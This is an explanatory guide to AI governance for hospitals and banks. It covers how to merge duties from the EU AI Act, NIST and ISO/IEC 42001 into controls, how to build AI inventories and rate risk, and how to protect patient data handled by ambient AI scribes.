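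The intent test checks whether two duties require the same action on the same object. In the worked example, 12 duties all concerned datasets. Some required complete and representative data, while others required people to look for unfair bias. Because the actions differed, the 12 duties became two controls.

The evidence test checks whether one document would satisfy an assessor asking about either duty. If not, the duties can still share a control, but the control needs two documents.

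If one of two duties is stricter, the control takes its wording and keeps a link to the other. Duty A is stricter than duty B if every way of meeting A also meets B, but some ways of meeting B don't meet A. For instance, the three instruments all require documentation, but only the EU AI Act specifies the contents in detail, so Butt and colleagues use the Act as the standard. Often neither duty is stricter because each requires something the other leaves out, so the control has to include both requirements.

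Whoever makes these decisions should write down the reasons. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's mapping method, written for cybersecurity and privacy documents. Scarfone and colleagues warn that many existing mappings record only that two items are related, so users cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap. They suggest, among other remedies, labelling each link as equal, subset, superset, intersecting or unrelated. They also advise mappers to state who the mapping is for and to have other experts review a sample early.

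### Using a crosswalk that someone else made

Ready-made crosswalks can save time, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than a dozen. NIST checks that each crosswalk describes the NIST framework accurately, but it does not endorse the other document or promise that either one fully covers the other. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 was supplied by Microsoft and uses the final draft of that standard.

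The crosswalk on NIST's site shows why the labels matter. It links ISO's control on verification and validation to at least ten items in NIST's framework without explaining how they relate. Another NIST item, Measure 2.3, calls for testing under conditions similar to those in which people will use the system. The crosswalk links it to ISO's controls on data quality and monitoring, but not to the one on verification and validation. A hospital that looked up the verification and validation control and copied the linked NIST items would therefore miss Measure 2.3, which is arguably the most important testing item for a hospital.

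Published crosswalks can also contain errors. Butt and colleagues cite ISO controls numbered as high as A.18, although the nine areas in the standard's Annex A run from A.2 to A.10. Their software checked every link in their catalogue and found none broken, but it could only check the catalogue against itself, so it could not detect references to controls that do not exist in the standard. The method is still useful, but a hospital should take its references from the standard.

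### One control worked through: testing before use

Suppose the hospital wants a single control on testing AI before clinicians use it. The three instruments approach the matter differently.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against suitable metrics and thresholds, set in advance, before putting it on the market or into service. In the NIST framework, Measure 2.1 covers recording the test sets, metrics and tools, Measure 2.3 covers testing under realistic conditions, and Measure 2.5 covers showing that the system is valid and reliable and recording the limits of that finding. Manage 1.1 covers deciding whether to go ahead. In ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to document how it will verify and validate a system and by what criteria, and A.6.2.5 requires it to plan the deployment and meet the conditions for release before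 deploying.

Splitting these requirements into single duties gives the following crosswalk:

| Single duty | EU AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pass marks in advance | Article 9 | No clear match in these items | A.6.2.4, in part |
| Test before use | Article 9 | Measure 2.5 | A.6.2.4 |
| Test in realistic conditions | Article 9, in part | Measure 2.3 | No clear match in these controls |
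| Record the test material and measures | Article 11 | Measure 2.1 | A.6.2.4 |
| Record the system's known limits | Article 13 | Measure 2.5 | A.6.2.7 and A.8.2 |
| Decide whether to go ahead | No direct match | Manage 1.1 | A.6.2.5 |

All six duties are part of checking a system before people depend on it, so the hospital can reasonably put them in one control. Monitoring the same system after launch is a different activity, so it gets a separate control.

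The strictness test shows what the wording has to include. A supplier could satisfy Article 9 with a careful test on its own recordings and never try the product in a noisy clinic. A hospital could satisfy Measure 2.3 by trying the scribe in that clinic, and then decide afterwards what counts as a pass. Neither duty contains the other, so the control needs both. The hospital might write:

Before clinicians use an AI system with patients, its owner tests the version the hospital will install. The owner runs the test in conditions like those in the clinics that will use the system, against pass marks the hospital has already set. The owner records the test material, measures, results and known limits. A named executive then decides in writing whether to go ahead.

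The hospital would enter this in its control register with the following details:

- **Applies to:** every AI system that could affect a patient's care.
- **Sources:** the articles, items and controls in the table, each with a note on whether it binds the hospital. An English hospital would add NHS England's guidance.
- **Evidence:** a dated test plan with the pass marks, the scored notes from the test consultations, the version number of the scribe, the supplier's own test report and the signed decision.
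- **Owner:** the clinical safety officer.
- **Reason for the wording:** the Act contributes the pass marks and NIST the realistic conditions.

Noting whether each source is binding helps prevent the common mistake of presenting a voluntary control as a legal duty. Article 9 does not bind a hospital that only uses a scribe, and Article 26 does not require deployers to test a system before use. The hospital is therefore meeting this standard by choice, and it should not tell its board that the Act requires it. For a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model, the same entry would record a legal duty from December 2027.

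The evidence comes from two organisations, because only the supplier can describe its own tests and only the hospital can decide whether they are good enough for its patients. In such cases, Butt and colleagues split the control into a duty to produce the evidence and a duty to accept it, and connect the two with a contract. If the contract doesn't oblige the supplier to hand over its test report, the hospital cannot complete the control.

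### Where the mapping fails

A crosswalk can make two requirements look interchangeable when they are not, especially with certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, and Dhiman calls treating it as proof a category error that could create legal liability. The crosswalk puts the ISO control and the Act's article in the same row, so someone who marks the row complete when the certificate arrives also marks the legal duty complete. The register should therefore record progress separately for each source.

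The instruments also govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation and the Act mostly concerns individual systems, so a single policy can satisfy the standard without meeting the Act's requirements. A hospital with an AI scribe, a sepsis alert and a triage tool needs only one testing policy, but it needs three sets of test results, because the policy is not evidence that each tool was tested.

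Legal risk and measured risk can also differ. The Act assigns a system to a tier mainly by its purpose, before anyone has measured how often it goes wrong, while NIST's framework treats risk as something to measure where people use the system. The scribe is probably not high-risk in law, despite the errors in its notes. Dhiman gives the opposite case, a tool that decides which scans a radiologist should read first. It remains high-risk in law even if careful testing shows little remaining risk. Dhiman advises recording the legal tier, the measured risk and the organisation's own assessment side by side. Averaging them would be meaningless, and a good test result could lead the organisation to overlook a legal duty.

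Some provisions have no equivalent in the other frameworks. The Act lets organisations use sensitive personal data to look for bias under certain conditions, and Butt and colleagues found no comparable permission in the other two instruments. In the largest of their transport scenarios, their 12 controls covered 141 of the 154 duties. The other 13 included internal audits, management reviews and the registration of systems. A hospital needs a separate list for such duties, because a duty that does not fit any control is easy to overlook.

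### Whether merging is worth the work

The main argument for merging is that it cuts duplicated work. Butt and colleagues estimate that an organisation following the three instruments separately would need 37 documents, and that merging them would reduce this to 20, a 46% reduction. Across their four scenarios, the reduction ranged from 25% to 50%. It was smallest in the smallest scenario, a rural road junction with two AI components, where the number of documents fell from 16 to 12.

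These figures are weak evidence. Butt and colleagues invented the scenarios and drew up the list of 37 documents themselves. When they tried lists of 33 and 41, the saving in the larger scenarios moved to 39% and 51%. They counted documents, not hours of work, and one merged document may take longer to write than either of the two it replaces. A hospital that buys a few AI products should expect some saving but has no good basis for estimating how much.

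Merging also makes it easier to keep incident records consistent, though this benefit is harder to measure. If an AI scribe adds a made-up allergy to a patient's notes, a hospital with three separate governance systems may produce three accounts of the incident, and they may not match. With a single register, the hospital has one account to correct and to show to everyone who asks.

The links to sources also make it easier to update controls when the law changes. Colorado's original AI law let organisations rely on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence. In 2026 the state replaced that law and dropped the provision. An organisation with a crosswalk could find every control linked to the old law, delete those links and keep the controls it still needed for other reasons.

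The argument against merging is that it treats different duties as equivalent and loses detail, and that nobody may notice. Butt and colleagues tested this by regrouping their 154 duties. With 36 controls, each control drew on only one framework, so they had merged nothing across frameworks. Eight controls did as well as 12 on their measures of structure. Yet the set of eight combined data quality with bias, and risk assessment with risk treatment, although different people do these jobs at different times. The measures could not detect this loss, so an organisation cannot rely on them to decide when to stop merging.

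The grouping also depends on who does it. Butt and colleagues did all the coding within their own team. They plan to have two independent practitioners code a sample of 30 duties, and to revise the method if the two disagree too often. They also have not measured how much work it takes to keep a crosswalk current. That work could matter a great deal to a hospital, since the EU amended its AI Act this year and NIST is revising its framework.

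A hospital without an AI specialist can limit these problems by merging less. It could start with its national health guidance and the law that binds it, then add items from one voluntary framework where they fill a gap. It should keep the original wording of each duty beside the merged control so a reader can see what the merger left out. It should also ask a lawyer and a clinician to check a sample of rows before it completes the rest. Banks can save some effort by starting from a control matrix written for their sector.

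When it is unclear which rules apply, an organisation has to choose how much to comply with. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts the NIST AI RMF to Canadian law, recommends "prudent compliance", which means meeting every requirement that might apply. It argues that Canadian requirements mostly add to one another and seldom conflict, so meeting them all costs less than paying lawyers to find the legal minimum. Where requirements do conflict, people have to weigh them and decide.

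This advice is sensible for controls that take little effort. A hospital that already tests its scribe loses little by setting the pass marks first. The advice works less well for demanding duties that the law places on someone else. The Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems covers the product's design choices and training methods, which a hospital cannot document for a scribe it has only bought. Butt and colleagues' rule is more practical because it selects the strictest requirement that the parties involved can carry out. For the scribe, the hospital would ask the supplier for whatever documentation it has and record what the supplier refuses to provide.

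## Listing AI uses and matching controls to risk

A hospital can reserve full testing for dangerous uses of AI only if it knows what AI it has and rates the risk of each use sensibly. If it fully tested every tool, it would spend as much effort on software that summarises staff meetings as on software that warns of sepsis.

### Building an inventory

An AI inventory is a list of an organisation's AI uses, with enough detail to judge the risk of each. It should cover more than product names, because one product can have many uses. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose employees all have ChatGPT. They might use it to summarise loan applications, support compliance reports or draft messages to clients. These uses carry different risks, and the bank may have no record of any of them.

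No single department in a hospital knows about every use, so the person who compiles the inventory has to combine several sources:

1. Go through the software contracts and mark those that mention AI.
2. Ask every existing supplier which AI features its product contains, which are switched on and how it will announce new ones.
3. Ask each department what its staff use, including free websites and phone apps, and promise not to punish anyone for answering.
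4. Have the IT department check network records for visits to well-known AI services.
5. Add anything that the hospital's own data team has built, and anything still on trial. Banks commonly list models under development as well as those in use, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).
6. From then on, make an inventory entry a condition of buying an AI product or switching on an AI feature.

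AI features added to existing software are the hardest to find because nobody buys them separately. For example, the supplier of a hospital's patient record system might use a routine update to add a button that summarises a patient's history. The hospital would have no new contract to review, and the only announcement might be a line in the release notes.

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which sets AI rules for US federal agencies, excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. This exclusion keeps lists of AI uses short, but a hospital should not copy it, because a word processor that rewrites a discharge letter can change a dose. The hospital could instead give each ordinary product one line for its harmless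 features, such as spelling correction, and a separate entry for any feature that reads patient data, writes text for the record or recommends an action.

An entry needs to record what the system may do as well as what it is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of a document for US bank examiners, lists the boundaries that a bank may write down before deployment. They include what the system is and is not for, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. An entry for the scribe based on that list might look like this:

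| Field | Entry for the scribe |
|---|---|
| Use and owner | Drafts notes of outpatient consultations; owned by the lead outpatient doctor |
| Product | Supplier, product name and version, and the underlying model if the supplier discloses it |
| Limits | Staff may not use it to suggest diagnoses or treatments |
| Users | Trained doctors in two clinics |
| Data and access | Recordings of consultations; can save drafts in the patient record |
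| Actions without approval | None beyond saving a draft |
| Who could be harmed | Patients whom someone treats on the basis of a wrong note |
| Human check | The doctor corrects and approves every note |
| Reasons to suspend it | Repeated medication errors, a data leak or an unannounced change of model |
| Status | On trial |
| Rating | Level of risk, the reasons for it, who decided and the next review date |

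The completed list can reveal risks that no single entry shows. If the scribe, the record system's summary button and the chatbot on the hospital's website all run on the same language model, one faulty update could affect all three at once. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls this aggregate risk, a term that covers shared data and assumptions as well as direct links between models.

Federal agencies must update their inventories at least once a year and publish them, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for a hospital, but suppliers change their products more often, so the owner of each use should also update its entry whenever the purpose, the users or the model changes.

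### Scaling controls to the organisation

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts the NIST AI RMF for banks, insurers and similar firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial organisations, and the US Treasury released it in February 2026. It is not mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

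The framework contains 230 control objectives, which are policies, processes or steps that reduce an AI risk. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by contributors to the framework, counts 81 under NIST's govern function, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. An organisation fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, and the stage determines how many of the objectives apply. The stage descriptions below condense KPMG's, and the objective counts come from the Cyber Risk Institute via FTI Consulting.

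| Stage | The organisation's use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | AI plays no part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | A few isolated tools do non-critical tasks | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical business decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | AI works autonomously in critical functions, with sensitive data or models built in-house | 230 |

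The questionnaire covers business impact, governance, how the organisation deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals and the sensitivity of its data. Each stage has a statement on each of these six subjects. The organisation starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any statement applies. One advanced use can therefore determine the stage for the whole organisation.

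Stage models like this one are often called maturity models, which can mislead. OMB uses "AI maturity" to mean an organisation's capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, so more is better. In the financial framework, a high stage mostly means that the organisation depends heavily on AI and has more to control, so a bank can reach the Embedded stage with very poor governance.

FTI Consulting applied the questionnaire to its hypothetical bank, which provides a chatbot for customers and ChatGPT for employees. It considered the choice between Minimal and Evolving a matter of opinion, but recommended Evolving, which adds 67 objectives, because a bank that underestimates its stage may miss controls it needs. The advice is cautious, but FTI sells help with this sort of work. KPMG's summary gives a firmer reason to choose Evolving. It describes AI at the Minimal stage as neither used by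 people outside the organization nor handling sensitive data, and the bank's customers use its chatbot.

The framework is also awkward to start, because a bank needs at least a rough inventory to answer the questionnaire reliably, and building an inventory is itself one of the framework's control objectives, with six parts. FTI Consulting sensibly recommends making the inventory first.

### Scaling controls to the model

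American bank regulators have long supervised the risks of statistical models. Their main guidance, SR 11-7, issued in 2011, shaped how banks test and document models such as credit scores. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published two months earlier, still listed SR 11-7 among its references.

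SR 26-2 rates each model separately, using four ideas:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with complexity, poor data and the number of important assumptions.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the value of the loans that a model affects.
- Purpose is what the model is for. A model that a bank uses to meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally carries more risk than others.
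- Materiality combines exposure and purpose, and determines how much oversight the model deserves.

A bank then considers inherent risk together with materiality. A complicated model that affects no important decisions may need only an inventory entry and an occasional check that its role has not grown, while a simple model that prices half the bank's mortgages warrants rigorous testing and review. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if people use it for something its designers did not intend.

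Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The guidance calls this kind of review "effective challenge". Hospitals could borrow the idea, because a junior analyst who correctly rates a tool as dangerous may lack the authority to stop a chief surgeon from using it.

Regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. It is non-binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

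The third limit is that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It tells banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must therefore resolve many of the concerns about AI themselves. The exclusion is understandable, since much of the guidance depends on comparing a numerical estimate with what later happened, and a letter drafted by generative AI contains no such estimate. But it means the guidance doesn't cover the tools that bank staff are most likely to have adopted recently.

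In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have done so. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

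The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for what the law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary AI products. The framework, OCC (2026), applies mainly to generative AI and agents and creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests that a bank may rate a use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight. These matter more than the system's technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

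This approach suits a hospital well. An ambient scribe uses far more sophisticated AI than most sepsis alerts, but sophistication is a poor guide to which could do more harm. Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and which other systems depend on the result.

### Scaling controls to the effect on people

US federal agencies have firmer rules. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, health and safety, or access to credit, jobs and public services. Significant effects on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets also count.

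OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; decisions on benefits and federal loans; and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. Having a person review the output does not automatically exempt a use.

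An agency must then do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test it before deployment;
- complete an AI impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal;
- let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, for instance if the requirement would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements and has no exemption or waiver, the agency must end that use.

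Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and the results were uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not respond.

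These are early results, and an agency with a missing inventory may still have applied the safeguards. Some agencies had also been through long government shutdowns. But similar requirements had existed since March 2024 under the previous administration, so the agencies had about two years to prepare. A hospital with no AI specialist should expect this work to take longer than its project plan allows.

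### Carrying out an AI impact assessment

An AI impact assessment covers every kind of harm that a system could do. It is wider than a data protection impact assessment because a system can injure someone without misusing any personal data. OMB's version has seven parts. A hospital could adapt them to the scribe as follows:

1. **Purpose and benefit.** State what the scribe is for and how the hospital will measure the benefit against current practice. This requires knowing how long doctors spend on notes now and how often their own notes contain errors.
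2. **Data and capability.** Describe the data behind the product and whether they suit the hospital's patients. If the supplier will not say whose voices it used for testing, record that as a gap.
3. **Potential impacts.** List who could suffer, how, and what the hospital will do about it. Include the effects of not using the scribe, such as tired doctors and unapproved apps.
4. **Reassessment.** Set a date for the next review and name the changes that would bring it forward, such as a new underlying model.
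5. **Costs.** Include integration, training and the time doctors spend checking drafts, as well as the licence.
6. **Independent review.** Ask someone in the organisation who had no part in the project to look for gaps, and attach their comments.
7. **Acceptance.** Have the person who accepts the remaining risk read those comments and sign.

The section on impacts takes the most thought. A doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a patient representative could walk through a consultation and ask at each point what the scribe might get wrong, who would notice and how soon. A useful entry is specific enough to act on, such as "The patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft leaves it out, and another doctor prescribes penicillin from the note," rather than "inaccurate output." The hospital can then prevent the scribe from changing the allergy field and require doctors to confirm allergies with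 the patient before they approve the note.

The hospital also has to be willing to reject the product. If the reviewer gets the form after the executive has signed the contract, the assessment can do little except describe risks the hospital has already accepted. Completed forms are weak evidence of good assessments. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 90 sets of entries show that staff completed the forms, but not how carefully they thought about each use.

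### Sorting four uses

The methods often give different ratings because they measure different things. Suppose we apply all of them to four uses, regardless of the sector each method was written for. Three are in the hospital: meeting summaries, the ambient scribe, and a sepsis alert that the hospital's own data team built to warn staff when a patient's test results suggest a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fourth is a credit-scoring model that a bank built to decide on loans.

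| Use | Financial framework: likely stage | SR 26-2 | OMB's high-impact test | Suggested rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Minimal, if the meetings involve no sensitive data | Excluded as generative AI | Not high-impact | Low |
| Ambient scribe | Evolving, because it handles sensitive data | Excluded as generative AI | Uncertain | High at first, then perhaps medium |
| Sepsis alert | Embedded, because it is an in-house model in a critical function | Covered in principle, but materiality is hard to apply | Presumed high-impact | High |
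| Credit scoring | Embedded | Covered, and material if it affects many loans | High-impact | High |

The methods differ most on the AI scribe. SR 26-2 leaves it out, while OMB's test depends on whether the note is a principal basis for treatment. The doctor who held the consultation probably relies on memory as much as on the note, but a doctor who sees the patient six months later may have only the note.

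Given the errors that Fox and colleagues found, the hospital should start by rating the scribe as high risk. A doctor checks every draft, which could justify a medium rating, but the hospital has not yet tested whether this check works. It should lower the rating only if a trial shows that its doctors catch the serious mistakes. If the scribe is later allowed to send referrals, the rating should go back up.

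SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a hospital that applied it literally might give a sepsis alert for 20 beds a lower risk rating than a model that forecasts the hospital's income. Its method still works if the hospital measures exposure by the number of patients affected and the severity of the harm.

SR 26-2 is generally not aimed at banks with as little as $5 billion in assets, but a family wrongly refused a mortgage because of such a bank's credit scoring suffers just as much as one refused by a larger bank. OMB's test covers this harm because it includes access to credit, but it binds only federal agencies. A small American lender may therefore have to decide for itself to give credit scoring a high risk rating.

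The same software might summarise both a discussion of the car park and a meeting about cancer patients' treatment. The summary of the treatment meeting could influence someone's care, so that use needs its own entry in the list and a higher risk rating.

The financial framework rates the organisation as a whole, so it is useful for planning a governance programme but does not show the hospital which tool to examine first. The sepsis alert alone would probably place the hospital at the Embedded stage and bring in all 230 objectives.

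For the tools themselves, a hospital could ask how bad the worst plausible error would be, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and what the system can do without approval. The most worrying answer should set the rating. An average would let harmless features hide a dangerous one. Each rating then brings its own controls:

- **Low:** an inventory entry, a rule on what data staff may enter, and a yearly check that the use has not changed.
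- **Medium:** all of these, plus an impact assessment, the hospital's full control on testing before use, and regular monitoring.
- **High:** all of these, plus review by an expert from outside the project, tighter limits on what the system can do alone, and a rehearsed way of working without it.

### Where inventories and ratings go wrong

Staff have little reason to report a tool for the AI inventory if they expect to lose it. A doctor who reports using an unapproved AI scribe may have to go back to typing notes, and colleagues will learn to keep quiet. The hospital will get more honest answers if it offers an approved alternative, or at least decides quickly whether to allow the tool. It should still stop dangerous uses at once. FTI Consulting argues that an inventory can be useful without being perfect, which is right as long as someone keeps adding to it. Even a complete inventory can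 be unhelpful if it does not sort AI uses by risk. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government, published an inventory that did not do this.

AI uses can all end up rated low-risk because a high rating creates work for the person who wants the tool, so that person should not have the final say. FedScoop found that, around the compliance deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Both agencies exempted themselves from the safeguards for those uses.

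The new ratings may well be correct. An office assistant is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and an agency that rated everything high would waste effort. But the timing looks bad, and outsiders can judge the ratings only if the agencies publish their reasons. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary each time they decide that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. A hospital could have its governance committee review every lowered rating and a sample of the low ones. It should also set an end date for each trial, so that staff cannot avoid a rating by calling a permanent tool a pilot.

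The financial framework can overwhelm small organisations with controls. Moving from the Initial to the Minimal stage raises the number of control objectives from 21 to 126, even if an organisation has adopted only a few low-risk tools. The guide to the objectives runs to more than 400 pages, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. It gives five example controls for each objective, or 1,150 in all. The examples are not requirements, but a compliance officer who works alone may not feel free to ignore them.

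Staff who face a lot of paperwork may fill in forms without thinking, or avoid the process and use AI in secret. FTI Consulting's advice to choose the higher stage when in doubt makes these problems more likely at a small bank. The bank could instead start with the framework's Quick Start Guide, which the Cyber Risk Institute provides for organisations at an early stage. Many of the framework's objectives also overlap with work that a bank already does. FTI Consulting expects its hypothetical bank to have some version of the controls on choosing suppliers, monitoring performance and responding to incidents.

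A small hospital can save effort by approving similar uses together. OMB encourages agencies to do this when the uses have closely related settings and substantially similar risks. Ten departments that use the same software to summarise routine administrative meetings need only one assessment between them. The hospital can then spend the time it saves on riskier uses, such as a sepsis alert.

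## Protecting personal and confidential data

The inventory entry for the scribe lists "recordings of consultations" as its data, but a single recording can leave copies with several companies. The hospital has to trace a recording from the microphone to its deletion before deciding how to protect it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), warns that AI tools often move data in ways that are not obvious, for example by pulling information from other systems or storing it briefly in logs.

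Two laws set most of the rules for hospitals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data in the EU, and the United Kingdom has kept a very similar version. In the United States, HIPAA covers most hospitals, health insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them.

Under the GDPR, the hospital is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The scribe company is normally a processor, which acts on the hospital's instructions. These roles are separate from those in the EU AI Act, so one company can be both a provider under the Act and a processor under the GDPR. Under HIPAA, the company is a business associate, and the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it.

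### From the microphone to deletion

An AI scribe that records a consultation may also pick up a relative or the patient in the next bay. English hospitals need a lawful basis for recording under both the UK GDPR and the duty of confidentiality. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* identifies implied consent as the most likely basis under that duty. Doctors therefore do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient about it at the start of the session and cannot use it if the patient refuses.

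American hospitals also have to follow state laws on recording conversations. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that health care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Van Alstin reports that the parent who first sued in the Dayton case says nobody told the family the scribe was on. *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (The Markup, 2026) describes how mental health providers are also recording more sessions with AI, which worries patients and practitioners. A hospital could introduce AI scribes in its psychiatric clinics last.

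When the doctor's phone or computer sends the audio to the supplier, an attacker could intercept it or a badly configured app could send it to the wrong place. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk" and gives encryption as an example. HIPAA requires the hospital to assess the risks to electronic patient data and protect against them.

In an AI tool for writing clinical notes, one model turns speech into text and another drafts the note. Different companies may run the two models on a third company's computers. Encryption in transit does not stop these companies from reading the data, because their computers usually have to decrypt it to process it. HIPAA requires hospitals to limit access to patient data and monitor its use. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises hospitals to confirm that their agreements cover every company in the chain, including hosting providers.

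When an AI scribe records a ten-minute consultation, the hospital can end up storing the audio, a transcript, a draft note, the approved note and backups of each. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it for their purpose. According to NHS England, a hospital could delete the audio and transcript once the clinician has approved the note, unless it needs them to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy.

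Patients may also be able to obtain any recordings the hospital keeps. In England they can ask for the audio and transcript as well as the note, and the hospital has one month to respond. A Washington judge has ruled that patients have no right to an AI scribe's audio, comparing it to handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling was one of the first of its kind in the United States, and other courts may disagree.

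The supplier may want to improve its product by training it on the recordings. Permission to use data for a patient's care does not automatically cover this. NHS England tells hospitals to ensure that the supplier uses patient data only for the individual's care. A supplier that decides on its own purposes for the data may become a joint controller. In the United States, organisations cannot rely on identifiable patient data to train a general-purpose model, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Training with such data requires a closed system, the right permissions and a plan for destroying the data afterwards.

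Deleting data in an AI scribe may leave copies in backups, in logs and with subcontractors. The hospital must also be able to pause deletion, because NHS England tells it to do so for a patient's data when that patient asks for a copy of a recording. A product that deletes everything after seven days therefore needs a way to keep individual files longer.

### Aims without methods

The laws and frameworks often state what a hospital should achieve without explaining how. Lawmakers do this partly so that the rules will still apply when technology changes, but it means that even a hospital with few specialists must work out the details itself.

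| Source | Aim | What the hospital still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Keep data no longer than necessary | How many days to keep audio and transcripts |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Provide security appropriate to the risk | Which encryption standard to demand |
| NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.10 | Examine and document privacy risk | How to find the risks and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A.7 | Define and document how the organisation manages data for AI | What those processes contain |

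A proposed update to HIPAA's Security Rule, which will not arrive before July 2027, has the same weakness. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association objects that this would force organisations to guess what compliance means. The association represents companies that sell electronic record systems, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its objection is reasonable because the department proposing the rule has named specific NIST publications in its guidance on data breaches. The association would prefer the rule to cite a set of health care security practices that the department last updated in 2023.

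The hospital should therefore write its own figures into its controls. For example, it could require the supplier to delete audio within seven days of the doctor approving the note, except for a small random sample that two named people may use for 30 days to check accuracy. No law sets these figures, but the hospital can defend them if it records why it chose them.

### The data protection impact assessment

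The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* says an AI scribe will very probably need one because scribes usually process sensitive data on a large scale and automatically evaluate personal aspects of people, and because the public does not yet understand the technology well.

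Article 35 sets the minimum contents:

1. **Describe the processing and its purpose.** The map of the recording's journey can supply most of this.
2. **Judge whether it is necessary and proportionate.** The hospital should ask whether it could save the same amount of time with less data, for example by deleting audio sooner or switching the scribe off during small talk.
3. **Assess the risks to people.** These include embarrassment, discrimination and patients keeping quiet about something important because a machine is listening.
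4. **Set out the measures that will reduce the risks.** Each measure needs an owner and a date.

An entry might say that the supplier's staff could listen to a patient describing domestic violence, and that the patient's partner might work for the supplier. The hospital could respond by requiring its written approval for any human review of recordings and a log of everyone who opens one. It would then judge how much risk remains. If the risk is still high, the hospital must consult the data protection regulator before it starts.

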